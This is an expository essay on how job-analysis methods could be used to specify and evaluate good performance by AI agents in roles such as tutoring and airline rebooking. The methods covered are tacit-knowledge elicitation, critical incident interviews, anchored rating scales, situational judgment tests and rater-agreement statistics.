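# Eliciting tacit expert judgment to specify what good AI performance in a role means

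## What would it take to say what good performance in a role means?

Job analysis is the systematic study of what a job consists of and what doing it well requires. Employers use it to design selection tests, training courses and appraisal forms. Developers of AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out multi-step work with tools, need the same kind of job description, both for telling the agent how to act and for deciding whether it acted well. Several job analysis methods rely on interviews with people who already do the job well, but skilled people often cannot say what they do.

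*Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines one small part of a tutor's role, responding to a child's arithmetic mistake, using online tutoring chats with primary-school pupils in the southern United States. In one chat, the tutor asked for 15 − 6 and the child answered 11. The tutor, a novice, replied "That was a good effort." An experienced teacher rewrote the reply, telling the child that the answer was close and then counting down six numbers from 15 to 9. GPT-4, without guidance, congratulated the child on a correct answer. When given randomly chosen teaching decisions, it wrote "Actually, the correct answer is 9."

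If the job description were "correct the error", the bare correction would satisfy it as well as the teacher's counting does, even though the correction gives the child nothing to use on 16 − 7. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) instead lists eight criteria for a good reply: it recognises the mistake, points to where it lies, does not reveal the answer, offers correct and relevant guidance, makes the next step clear, fits what the pupil has said so far, encourages, and sounds natural.

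This list is a large improvement on "correct the error", but the teacher's reply fails it because counting down to 9 reveals the answer. Either the teacher slipped, or the rule against revealing answers has exceptions that experienced teachers follow but the list omits. The list also gives little guidance on diagnosing errors. A child could get 11 by miscounting or by always taking the smaller digit from the larger (6 − 5 = 1, keep the ten). Counting down helps with the miscount but may not correct the faulty rule.

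### Task, role and standard

A role is a continuing responsibility that spans many tasks, each with a beginning, an end and a result that someone can inspect. Part of the skill is seeing which task needs doing. A tutor, for example, decides whether to continue with subtraction or return to counting, and when a difficulty is serious enough to mention to the class teacher. Forty replies might each look good in isolation while the tutor fails to notice that the same child has made the same mistake in nine of those exchanges, and a specification built from single tasks would not cover that failure.

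The finished product can also hide the conduct that led to it. The child's page shows a 9 whether the child worked it out or copied it. Tests of AI agents have the same problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. When the right outcome is to leave a booking unchanged, an idle agent leaves the same record as one that checked the fare rules and declined the request. Good conduct can also fail to produce a good result, as when a tutor explains a method carefully and the child still answers "11".

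Specifying good performance also requires deciding how good is good enough. A minimum standard marks the point below which work is unacceptable, and for the tutor it would surely exclude praising a wrong answer or insulting the child. Excellence needs its own description, because a reply can avoid every listed fault and still be dull and unhelpful. Comparative ratings do not establish the minimum. The teachers in Wang and colleagues' study rated each reply against the original tutor's, from −2 to 2, so a high score shows that a reply was better than that novice's but not whether it was acceptable.

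### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in skilled work but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi wrote in a 1967 book that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). He had already explained how this happens in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist relies on many small muscular adjustments while attending to the ride as a whole, and attending to the adjustments disrupts the riding. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis worked the same way. Students learn the symptoms from a textbook, but this knowledge is useless until they can apply it at the bedside.

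Polanyi's discussion of faces bears most directly on specifications. Almost any verbal description of a person fits millions of others. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and the composite served only as one clue among several. Yet a witness may pick the right person out of an identification parade at once. Polanyi did not regard what can't be told as fixed. He allowed that motion studies can isolate some elements of a skill and help in training, but they miss the knack of putting the elements together. Any instruction leaves such a gap, which the learner has to close by intelligent effort.

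The sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge in the 1970s, when he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new laser design. He found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone. Some builders copied a short electrical lead from working models without knowing that its length mattered. In later work he distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, which *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* sets out as follows.

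Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people keep it secret, or it never occurs to an expert that the other person needs telling. Interviews are well suited to drawing it out. Each week, Wang and colleagues went through rewritten replies with maths teachers, asking what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. A few meetings were enough to show that the teachers were first judging how much the child understood.

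Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright that relates the radius of the turn to the speed and the angle of imbalance. No rider can use the formula, but a fast enough robot might, so Collins counts somatic knowledge as explicable in principle. However, the explanation comes from measurement, and a cyclist asked for it in an interview would either have no answer or give a wrong one.

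Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals pick it up by living or working in it. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baking, but it can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he leaves open that a future science of the social might. For the tutor, it would include knowing when teachers and parents at that school would start to see encouragement as false praise. An interviewer can collect experts' judgements on particular cases and some of their reasons, but not the sense of what is fitting that they would use to judge a new case.

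*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins conflates a person's knowledge with the process the person carries out. On his account, typing becomes less tacit once a machine can type, even though the typist has learned nothing new. This matters in practice because Collins's categories sort knowledge by what science can explain, which differs from what an expert can tell an interviewer. Most jobs also mix all three kinds, as Collins insists. No one can label each skill in a job as reachable or unreachable in advance.

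A good interview can elicit some of a field's collective knowledge, as a case from physics shows. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) revisits a survey in which Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists why they would ignore a competently written paper from the fringe of their field. The physicists gave usable reasons. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the style was off, and both journal and paper drew on a small circle that cited itself. A programmer could turn the last reason into an index of self-citation, but nobody could say at what value a paper should fail, and a specification would need that cut-off.

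An AI model may not need every norm spelled out. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that older programs followed rules that described a community from outside, whereas language models absorb the community's own language and so come much closer to human socialisation. Collins and Thorne add that models lack the spoken exchanges within closed groups of experts where new knowledge takes shape. How much has to be spelled out for a given role therefore depends a lot on how much of its practice people have written down. Teachers, for example, have published a great deal about arithmetic mistakes but very little about what a particular school expects.

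### Instructing and evaluating

People want a specification of good work both to instruct an agent before it acts and to evaluate what it has done. Wang and colleagues wrote a separate text for each purpose. Their guidance for acting covers three decisions: what sort of error the child has made (a guess, a misreading, a careless slip), which strategy to use, and what the strategy is meant to achieve. For evaluation, raters judge how useful, caring and human a reply sounds, and which reply they would rather use. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division, with decision steps for whoever writes the reply and a scale from 0 to 10 for whoever rates it.

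An instruction can use only what the agent knows at the time, but it can rely on the agent's intelligence to close Polanyi's gap. An evaluation can also draw on what happened afterwards, though different evaluators should reach the same verdict from it. Evaluation copes better with tacit knowledge, for the same reason that the identification parade works. A teacher who cannot state when a hint is right may still recognise a good one. Much of that advantage disappears once the teacher has to write the judgement down as a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) for an automated judge (an AI model that scores other models' work).

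Using advice to a tutor as a scoring criterion causes problems. "Ask a question" is sensible advice, but as a criterion it would give full credit to another GPT-4 reply to the child who said 11, which asked whether the child was sure and suggested trying again.

### Measuring agreement

If we use experts' verdicts as a standard, it matters whether the experts agree. Suppose two teachers, A and B, read the same 50 replies and mark each one that reveals the answer.

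| | B: reveals | B: does not reveal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reveals | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A: does not reveal | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 8 | 42 | 50 |

Percentage agreement is the share of replies on which the two teachers give the same verdict, which here is (6 + 38) / 50, or 88%. This overstates how well they agree, because most replies do not reveal the answer and even two careless raters would often give the same verdict. If B marked nothing, the teachers would still agree on 80% of replies.

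Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, describes chance agreement as what would result if each rater tossed a coin. In Cohen's version, the coin is weighted to match how often that rater uses each label. A marks 20% of replies and B marks 16%, so pₑ = 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.704, and κ = (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, which is what B would score by marking nothing. Fair coins would give 0.76 for the same table, so the score depends on how chance is defined.

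The gap between raw agreement and kappa appeared in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), where three language models labelled the same set of answers. On one category, their raw agreement was high but their kappa was low, because nearly every answer lacked the feature and the models disagreed on which few had it.

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement (Dₒ) with the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ), using the formula α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ. Here Dₒ is 6 / 50 = 0.12. Dₑ is the probability that two marks drawn at random from the pooled 100 (18 "reveals", 82 "does not reveal") would differ, which is 2 × 18 × 82 / (100 × 99) = 0.298. Alpha is therefore 0.60, almost the same as kappa. Cohen's kappa needs the same two raters on every item, as Caban points out, while alpha can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered scales on which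 a 1 against a 5 counts as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters when every item receives the same number of ratings.

Precision, recall and F1 use one rater's marks as the reference, in this case teacher A's. B marked 8 replies and 6 of them were right, a precision of 0.75. B found 6 of the 10 replies that A had marked, a recall of 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. It ignores the 38 replies that neither teacher marked, and if "does not reveal" were the category of interest, it would be 0.93. F1 and kappa values therefore cannot be compared directly. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports best F1 scores of about 0.58 to 0.72 for automatic scoring of tutor replies and a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.65 among the human annotators, but the similarity of these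 values does not show that the software is on a par with the annotators.

Researchers disagree about how much agreement is enough. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system goes into use. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, prefer to use the experts' own agreement on each criterion as the benchmark. Their experts' alphas ranged from 0.29 to 0.78. The experts agreed more on criteria with visible signs in the reply, such as questions that invite the other person to say more, and less on criteria that required judging whether the reply conveyed understanding. Their level of agreement is a fair benchmark for whether an automated judge could stand in for another expert, but a poor basis for approving a system, because a judge could meet it on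 a criterion where the experts barely agree, such as one with an alpha of 0.29.

### Reliability and validity

Kappa and alpha measure reliability, which is how consistent a measure is across raters or occasions. Validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. If teachers A and B both decided that a reply "gives guidance" whenever it contained a question mark, their kappa would be 1, but their scores would not measure guidance.

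Less obvious versions of this are common. Many tests of AI agents use a language model to play the customer, and Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Raters could agree on every one of those conversations and still misjudge how the agent would treat real customers, because they would be judging a distorted sample.

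The tutoring criteria are open to the same doubt. Four annotators applied the eight dimensions of Maurya and colleagues to a trial set and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65. All four had postgraduate degrees in computer science, and the researchers did not require teaching experience. Their agreement is good evidence that the definitions are clear, but weak evidence that an experienced teacher would make the same judgments. Wang and colleagues did use teachers, but acknowledge that they measured only the teachers' views. Checking validity requires a performance criterion, an independent measure of how well the job went. For this tutor, an obvious candidate is whether the child can work out 16 − 7 without help a week later.

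## How do critical incident interviews produce performance standards?

In the critical incident technique, an interviewer asks people who know a job to describe particular occasions when someone did it strikingly well or badly. Researchers then sort a large collection of these stories into a list of what the job requires. Describing an incident is easier than explaining a skill, because the person only has to remember what happened. An experienced airline clerk who is asked directly what good service consists of will probably say something like "listening to the passenger", which is less specific than an account of how a clerk handled a particular passenger.

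The method grew out of the Aviation Psychology Program, which selected and classified aircrew for the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. John Flanagan, one of its psychologists, later described the method in *The critical incident technique* (1954). An early project, described in DuBois's 1946 report on the program, reviewed the proceedings of the boards that dismissed trainee pilots. Instructors had given reasons such as "poor judgment", which did not specify what the trainee had done in the air. Flanagan's team began asking for specific events instead. Combat veterans described incidents that had significantly helped or harmed a mission, and pilots who had suffered vertigo described what they "saw, heard, or felt that brought on the experience", as Woolsey reports in *The Critical Incident Technique* (1986). She adds that the resulting lists were more helpful for selection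 and training than the earlier vague descriptions.

### What counts as an incident

Flanagan defines an incident as any observable activity complete enough in itself to support inferences and predictions about the person doing it. An incident is critical if an observer can tell what the person was trying to do and has little doubt about the effect. "She is wonderful with angry passengers" meets neither condition. *Critical Incidents* (Spencer-Oatey, 2013) reprints a passage in which Flanagan reserves the term "critical requirements" for what has made the difference, in a significant number of cases, between success and failure in an important part of the job, so a single incident is not enough to establish a requirement.

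Suppose an airline wants a standard for rebooking agents, a role an AI might fill, and a supervisor tells this story. A passenger whose ticket allowed no changes called to ask whether she could fly a day earlier. The first clerk told her she would have to buy a new ticket. She called again, and the second clerk checked the booking's history before answering. The airline had moved her connecting flight by four hours without telling her, and its rules entitle a passenger to one free rebooking after a change that large. The clerk offered her two earlier flights, read the new times back to her and made the change once she agreed.

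The story meets the definition, but the good result could have been luck. A careless clerk might have promised a free change without looking, and the booking system might have accepted it because the flight had been moved. *The Critical-Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* (Stitt-Gohdes, Lambrecht and Redmann) lists four things to ask about each incident: what led up to it, what the person did and why it worked or failed, what resulted, and whether the result was under the person's control. The last question would expose the careless clerk, provided the supervisor knows what the clerk looked at. Even then, the supervisor knows the call ended well and may credit the clerk with more foresight than the clerk had.

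Flanagan collected only examples of outstandingly effective or ineffective behaviour, because he held that observers can identify extremes more accurately than behaviour near the average. This makes interviewing efficient, but it also favours dramatic events. A clerk who handles two hundred ordinary date changes without a mistake gives the supervisor no incident to report. Ineffective incidents capture some routine work, since somebody will remember the day a clerk mistyped a passport number and the passenger missed the flight, but they miss routines that no one has visibly failed at. Stitt-Gohdes and colleagues recommend the technique for jobs with many acceptable ways to behave. For a step with one right answer, such as copying a passport number, a written procedure is a better source.

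David Tripp, an educationist also included in Spencer-Oatey's collection, went further and argued that most critical incidents in teaching are commonplace events that become critical when someone analyses them. His approach includes routine work but loses the advantage of Flanagan's, because two analysts may find different significance in the same ordinary lesson.

Some good work does not divide into incidents. In a study of women's self-actualisation, Woolsey and a colleague had to abandon the attempt to categorise single events, because respondents valued the overall kind of relationship that many events had formed. Byrne (2001), in *Critical incident technique as a qualitative research method*, raises a similar point about nursing, where meaning may come from combined experience rather than one clearly bounded event. A tutor's skill can also depend on many events, as when the tutor notices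 that a child has made the same mistake in nine separate exchanges. An interviewer can still learn about this skill by asking about the moment when the tutor noticed, but only if someone remembers such a moment.

### Flanagan's five steps

Researchers first define the general aim of the activity. They then plan the observations, collect and analyse incidents, and interpret and report the results. Flanagan called this procedure a flexible set of principles to adapt to each case.

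The aim has to be simple and precise, because interviewees use it to decide which incidents to report. Woolsey found defining the aim one of the more difficult steps. For a study of friendship, experts told her that the aim was "social support", which was too vague to use, and she eventually asked for occasions that had strengthened or deepened the bond between two people. Sometimes experts disagree about the aim itself. In a study of grief counselling that Woolsey cites, they could not agree whether counsellors should work towards "recovery" or "progress". The airline has a similar choice. A clerk who waives a fee for someone in distress has done well if the aim is to satisfy passengers, but badly if it is to apply the fare rules. Someone with authority over the role has to choose between these aims, because more interviews will not resolve the question.

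Planning includes choosing whom to ask. Gremler's *The Critical Incident Technique in Service Research* reviews 141 marketing studies that used the technique, and two of the studies it describes show how much this choice matters. Bitner, Booms and Tetreault analysed customers' accounts of 700 service encounters and found three kinds of employee behaviour behind satisfaction and dissatisfaction: recovering from failures, adapting to requests, and acting spontaneously. When Bitner and other colleagues later studied employees' accounts, they found a fourth kind, coping with problem customers. Customers had not reported it, presumably because few saw themselves as the problem. A standard for an AI service agent based only on customers' accounts would also omit this behaviour.

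Flanagan preferred to have trained observers watch the work directly, but he accepted recalled incidents "if suitable precautions are taken". *The critical incident technique as a tool for gathering data* (Marcella, Rowlands and Baxter, 2013) lists his four ways of collecting incidents: individual interviews, group interviews, questionnaires, and forms on which people record events. On questionnaires, people may describe what they usually do instead of a specific incident. Marcella and colleagues cite earlier researchers whose respondents did this despite the instructions. An interviewer can interrupt and ask about one occasion.

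The most common criticism of the technique is that it relies on memory. People forget incidents, and Gremler notes that they may reinterpret an event when they describe it long afterwards. Flanagan held that a researcher can take a report as accurate if its details are full and precise. This test screens out vague recollections, but a precise account can still be wrong, and stories tend to gain detail as people retell them. *Critical incident techniques* (2001) therefore urges researchers to interpret incidents using what psychologists know about memory and judgement. Researchers have a better check for recent office work, because they can compare the supervisor's story about the moved flight with the booking record.

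Embarrassment also distorts which incidents get collected. Marcella and colleagues wanted health and safety incidents from oil and gas companies, but had trouble recruiting firms that would discuss them. They ended up with four, chosen by the companies themselves, ranging from an Icelandic ash cloud to a chemical spill at a road junction. Employers have most reason to keep quiet about incidents of ineffective work, which are the ones that show what is unacceptable.

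Researchers begin the analysis by writing each incident on a card, grouping similar cards, and naming the groups. They start again if the result is unsatisfactory. They group the incidents according to the intended use, so the same incidents may be categorized differently for a training course than for a job description. Flanagan admitted that the work takes "insight, experience, and judgment", and Woolsey describes it as the most difficult and frustrating part of the method. To check the categories, independent judges sort the same incidents into them. Andersson and Nilsson (1964) suggested that judges should place 75% to 85% of incidents in the right category and 60% to 70% in the right subcategory.

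### How many incidents are enough?

Sample size in these studies is the number of incidents rather than the number of people interviewed. Flanagan thought that a simple activity might need 100 incidents and a complex one 2,000 to 4,000. The usual rule is to keep a running count of new behaviours and stop once another 100 incidents add only two or three. Woolsey planned to interview 80 people about friendship but stopped at 70 because the stories had become repetitive. Few studies approach Flanagan's larger figures. A critic quoted by Marcella and colleagues complains that researchers who study everyday information-seeking rarely collect enough incidents for a robust analysis or discuss Flanagan's warnings.

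The main evidence that the method gives stable results comes from Andersson and Nilsson, who applied it to the job of store manager in a Swedish grocery company. According to Woolsey, 95% of the categories had appeared once they had classified two-thirds of the incidents. Different interviewers and collection methods only slightly affected the number and structure of the incidents. Other methods of studying the job added no new information.

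These results are good evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of completeness, because the count levels off when people stop saying new things, even if they know more that they cannot put into words. If every store manager recognizes a customer's impatience from the same small movement without being aware of it, that cue will be missing from their accounts no matter how many incidents are collected. The comparison with other methods helps only to the extent that those methods capture what interviewees leave out. Later interviewers tried to learn more by taking a person through a single difficult case several times, a technique known as the critical decision method.

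### From incident to rating scale

In 1963, Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall, working with hospital nurses, invented the behaviourally anchored rating scale. It turns a list of job requirements into a way to rate how well a particular worker meets them. Each scale covers one aspect of the job and has short descriptions of behaviour, called anchors, beside its points. A rater can compare the worker with these descriptions instead of guessing what "5 out of 7" means.

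The builders first edit each story down to a single behaviour. The supervisor's story about the moved flight contains at least two. Opening the booking history belongs under finding out what the passenger is entitled to, and reading back the new times belongs under confirming before acting. The unedited story would fit either aspect.

The next step is retranslation, which Smith and Kendall named after the practice of checking a translation by having someone else translate it back into the original language. A second group of experts, who have not seen how the first group sorted the behaviours, receives them in mixed order and assigns each to one aspect from a list. The builders discard a behaviour if too few experts choose the intended aspect, with the cut-off commonly between 50% and 80%. The experts also rate how effective each behaviour is. The builders drop behaviours whose ratings vary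 widely and place the rest on the scale according to their average ratings.

The table shows an example for the aspect "finding out what the passenger is entitled to", using invented figures for 20 supervisors. A behaviour is kept only if at least 14 of the 20 assign it to this aspect and their ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how far the ratings spread) of no more than 1.5.

| Behaviour | Chose this aspect | Mean rating (1–7) | Standard deviation | Result |
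|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the booking history before quoting the fare rules, and finds that the airline's own change allows a free rebooking | 17 | 6.3 | 0.6 | Top anchor |
| Quotes the fare rules correctly, and checks the history only when the passenger objects | 16 | 3.8 | 0.9 | Middle anchor |
| Sells a new ticket without opening the booking | 18 | 1.5 | 0.7 | Bottom anchor |
| Waives the fee for a distressed passenger, against the fare rules | 9 | 4.1 | 2.1 | Discarded |

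Smith and Kendall worded their anchors as expectations, so the top one would begin "could be expected to open the booking history". A supervisor can then use it for a clerk who has never met this exact case. The anchor also omits that the passenger paid nothing, so the second group of experts judges the conduct without the result. This guards against credit for luck better than the original interview did.

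The discarded waiver would make a poor anchor because the supervisors disagreed about what sort of act it was and whether it was a good one. Still, knowing when to bend a fare rule may be the most demanding judgement in the job, and it resembles Collins's collective tacit knowledge. Retranslation improves a scale by removing such cases, but anyone writing instructions for an AI agent should keep them in a separate file, because each shows where the agent will need either a policy decision or a person to refer the case to.

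The extreme incidents Flanagan asked for also make it hard to fill the middle of a scale, so builders often ask for average incidents as well. Klieger, Kell and colleagues departed further from his method in *Development of the Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales for the Skills Demonstration*. They used about 430 incidents from managers to build scales for jobs that need mid-level skills, but took their seven aspects of performance mainly from earlier research. This saves much of the sorting, but because the incidents illustrate categories the researchers already had, they are less likely to reveal a requirement missing from the literature.

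### Do anchored scales produce better ratings?

Anchored scales take a lot of expert time, and from the 1970s researchers compared them with scales that take less. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974), pairs of supervisors in two large hospitals rated their nurses on Smith and Kendall's anchored scales and on a simpler numbered format. The supervisors agreed slightly more with each other, and were slightly more confident in their ratings, when they used the anchored scales. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975), 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates on anchored scales, on the same scales without the anchors, and on scales for personal traits. The anchored scales did somewhat better on three of four measures.

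Other comparisons were less favourable. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) tested three formats with 30 raters and found leniency in all of them, along with halo error, the tendency to let a general impression colour every score. Among 74 industrial technicians in the United States and 145 in Australia and New Zealand, anchored scales were no better than simple global ratings on any property examined, and the global ratings were slightly more closely related to an outside measure of performance.

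In 1980 the psychologists Frank Landy and James Farr called for a moratorium on research into rating formats, arguing that the search for rating errors had reached diminishing returns. The National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991) describes their argument as the start of a shift away from the study of scales. But most of the comparisons behind the moratorium judged a format by how much leniency or halo it produced, and these are poor signs of inaccuracy. A ward full of excellent nurses should get high ratings, and a nurse who is good at one part of the job is often good at others. The studies therefore give solid grounds for doubting that anchors cure leniency and halo, but weaker grounds for concluding that anchors leave accuracy unchanged.

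Training raters seems to do more than redesigning the rating form. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* reports higher agreement among raters whose training matched the format they used. In *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) tried to combine the two by including in the form the shared standard that such training teaches.

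Anchors have a better record in job interviews than in annual appraisals. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues, 2017) associates them with greater reliability, better prediction and less bias in interviews. A likely reason is that an interviewer scores an answer just after hearing it, whereas a supervisor filling in an annual form has to sum up months of half-remembered conduct. Someone evaluating an AI agent from a full record of its actions doesn't have to rely on distant memory either, so anchors may be more useful there than the disappointing results from annual appraisals suggest.

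Anchored scales are expensive, so Kell and colleagues also tried to build them from incidents collected through an online crowdsourcing platform, where 68 people answered 12 questions about four social skills. This may work for skills that most adults have, but it would not have produced an incident that depends on knowing the job, such as the one about the clerk who knew to look for a moved flight.

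### From incident to test question

Raters can use a rating scale only when they can observe someone doing the job. To test someone who has not yet started, test builders stop the account of an incident just before the critical behaviour and ask what should happen next. Candidates choose among several responses or rate each one in a situational judgment test, while in a situational interview they answer in their own words.

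The airline's question might read: "A passenger whose ticket allows no changes asks to fly a day earlier. How effective would each of these responses be?" The builders collect possible responses, often from people with varying experience of the job, and a panel of experts rates them to make the scoring key. The figures below, also invented, compare one candidate's ratings with the panel's average on a scale from 1 to 7.

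| Response | Experts' mean | Candidate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain that the ticket allows no changes and price a new one | 3.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Open the booking history to see whether the airline has changed a flight | 6.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Promise a free change to keep the passenger's goodwill | 1.7 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Pass the call to a supervisor | 3.6 | 4 | 0.4 |

The average distance is 0.75, and lower is better. Under a different rule, the candidate names only the best and worst responses and gets a point for each match with the experts. This candidate would then get full marks, and no one would notice the tendency to overrate a quick refusal. Some builders skip the panel and give credit for the responses that successful workers choose more often than unsuccessful ones, which requires an independent way of knowing which workers are successful.

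Multiple choice also reveals the most valuable part of the incident. The second clerk stood out by thinking of the booking history without a prompt, but the second row of the table supplies that prompt. A situational interview avoids this. The interviewer describes the call, writes down the answer and compares it with sample answers from the same incidents. A candidate who mentions checking for changes by the airline might score 5, one who quotes the rules and offers to ask a colleague might score 3, and one who sells the new ticket might score 1. Latham, Saari and colleagues (1980) found in *The Situational Interview* that scores from such interviews correlated 0.46 with supervisors' ratings for hourly workers and 0.30 for foremen.

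Two large meta-analyses have pooled the results of separate studies on how well situational judgment tests predict job performance. *Use of Situational Judgment Tests to Predict Job Performance* (McDaniel, Morgeson and colleagues, 2001) combined 102 correlations between test scores and job performance, covering 10,640 people, and estimated the average correlation at 0.34 after correcting for the unreliability of the performance measures. *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity* (McDaniel, Hartman and colleagues, 2007) combined 118 correlations, covering 24,756 people, and estimated the average at 0.26. Squaring these averages shows that test scores account for about 12% and 7% of the differences in performance. That is enough to help an employer choose among hundreds of applicants, but far too little to certify any one of them as competent.

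The later analysis also compared tests that ask what a person should do with tests that ask what the person would do. The two kinds predicted performance about equally well, but scores on the "should" questions were more closely related to general mental ability. A candidate who recognises the best response may still not act on it, and the same is true of an AI model.

The 2001 analysis directly compares tests based on a job analysis with tests developed without one. The first group correlated 0.38 with performance and the second 0.29. Job analysis may not explain the whole difference, because nobody randomly assigned the tests to the two groups, and an employer who pays for a job analysis probably also takes more care over the questions. In most of the studies, "performance" meant a supervisor's rating, so a test built from supervisors' stories may predict it partly because both reflect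 what supervisors notice and approve of.

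## Can excellent performers be told apart from poor ones?

A supervisor who describes how a good clerk handled the moved flight has already decided that the clerk was good. Any method that contrasts good workers with poor ones needs that decision first, and psychologists call the difficulty of making it the criterion problem. The problem is partly circular, because an airline studies its best clerks to learn what good rebooking is but needs some idea of good rebooking to choose which clerks to study.

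Researchers have often skipped this question. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), most studies that try to predict job success from applicants' characteristics assume that the measure of success, such as a supervisor's rating, is perfectly reliable and valid. The book describes a US military project that did not assume this and built its own performance measures, which were close enough to the actual work that job-holders, supervisors and policy makers would recognise the job in them.

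An airline could do something similar by having actors make the same thirty calls to every clerk, so that nobody would look good because of an easy shift. But someone would still have to decide how each call should have gone, and the exercise would be expensive, so most employers use supervisors' ratings, outcome records or nominations by colleagues instead.

### Ratings, records and nominations

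Supervisors know the aims of the work and see at least part of it, but they are prone to leniency and halo error and may hear only the calls that went wrong. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled earlier studies and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same workers' overall performance correlate at 0.52 on average.

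Suppose two supervisors rate the same 100 clerks and each names a top ten. If the ratings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and have a correlation of 0.52, the two lists will typically share three or four names, compared with one if the lists were drawn at random. Supervisors were more consistent with themselves than with each other, so part of a rating is a steady opinion particular to the rater. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* traces this worry back to 1920.

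Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because two supervisors can see different parts of a clerk's work. Psychologists disagree about whether supervisors as a group also see something that peers do not. Mount and colleagues concluded that two peers' ratings are no more alike than a supervisor's and a peer's, and several later studies agreed that the rater's position matters little. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes this. If Mount and colleagues are right, it matters little whether the airline asks supervisors or peers, provided it asks several people. Otherwise, the choice of judges partly determines which clerks count as excellent.

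Outcome records don't rely on opinion, but they include only what someone chose to record. If the airline ranks clerks by calls closed per hour, the clerk who told the passenger to buy a new ticket ranks above the one who opened the booking history. Records also reflect circumstances as well as conduct, as when the night shift gets most of the cancelled flights. An employer can reduce this second bias, but not the first, by comparing clerks only with others on the same shift.

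In nomination, colleagues or other informed people name the best performers without saying why. They may recognise good performance that they cannot describe, just as a witness may recognise a face at an identification parade. But nominations favour people with a reputation, so they may miss a clerk who quietly prevents trouble. Peers' ratings also agree with each other less than supervisors' ratings do, according to Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt.

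Whichever source the employer uses, someone has to decide which aspects of performance to include. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, describe an attempt to make the list comprehensive by borrowing an idea from personality research. Personality researchers assume that language has words for the differences between people that matter in practice, so collecting all the adjectives in a dictionary should capture those differences. Likewise, collecting the terms people already use to assess performance should capture the aspects of the job that matter. This guards against one researcher's oversights, but the list will still omit any aspect of the work that nobody in the profession has assessed.

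### How unreliable measures hide real differences

Random error in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them. Statisticians call this attenuation, and its size follows from a short formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose clerks' test scores have a reliability of 0.80 and their supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.52. If the true correlation between test scores and performance is 0.60, the observed correlation will be 0.60 × √(0.80 × 0.52), or about 0.39. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in performance that the test accounts for, so the test appears to account for 15% when it really accounts for 36%.

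Averaging several supervisors' ratings reduces the loss. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rater. Using four supervisors would raise reliability from 0.52 to 0.81, so the true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.48. Finding four supervisors who each know the clerk's work is difficult.

Researchers also use the attenuation formula in reverse to estimate a true correlation from an observed one, as the meta-analyses of situational judgment tests did for their performance measures. The estimate depends heavily on which reliability they use. The observed correlation of 0.39 becomes 0.60 with the reliability between supervisors (0.52), but only 0.47 with a supervisor's consistency with himself (say, 0.85). Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt warn against using the second kind of reliability in place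 of the first.

No version of the correction deals with errors that raters share, such as a common habit of mistaking brisk confidence for competence.

### Behavioural event interviews

In 1973 the psychologist David McClelland argued that employers should test for competencies, defined clusters of behaviour associated with job success, as an alternative to academic intelligence tests. The behavioural event interview, adapted from Flanagan's critical incident interview, is designed to identify these competencies. *Identifying Competencies with Behavioral-Event Interviews* (McClelland, 1998) describes the procedure and 25 years of results.

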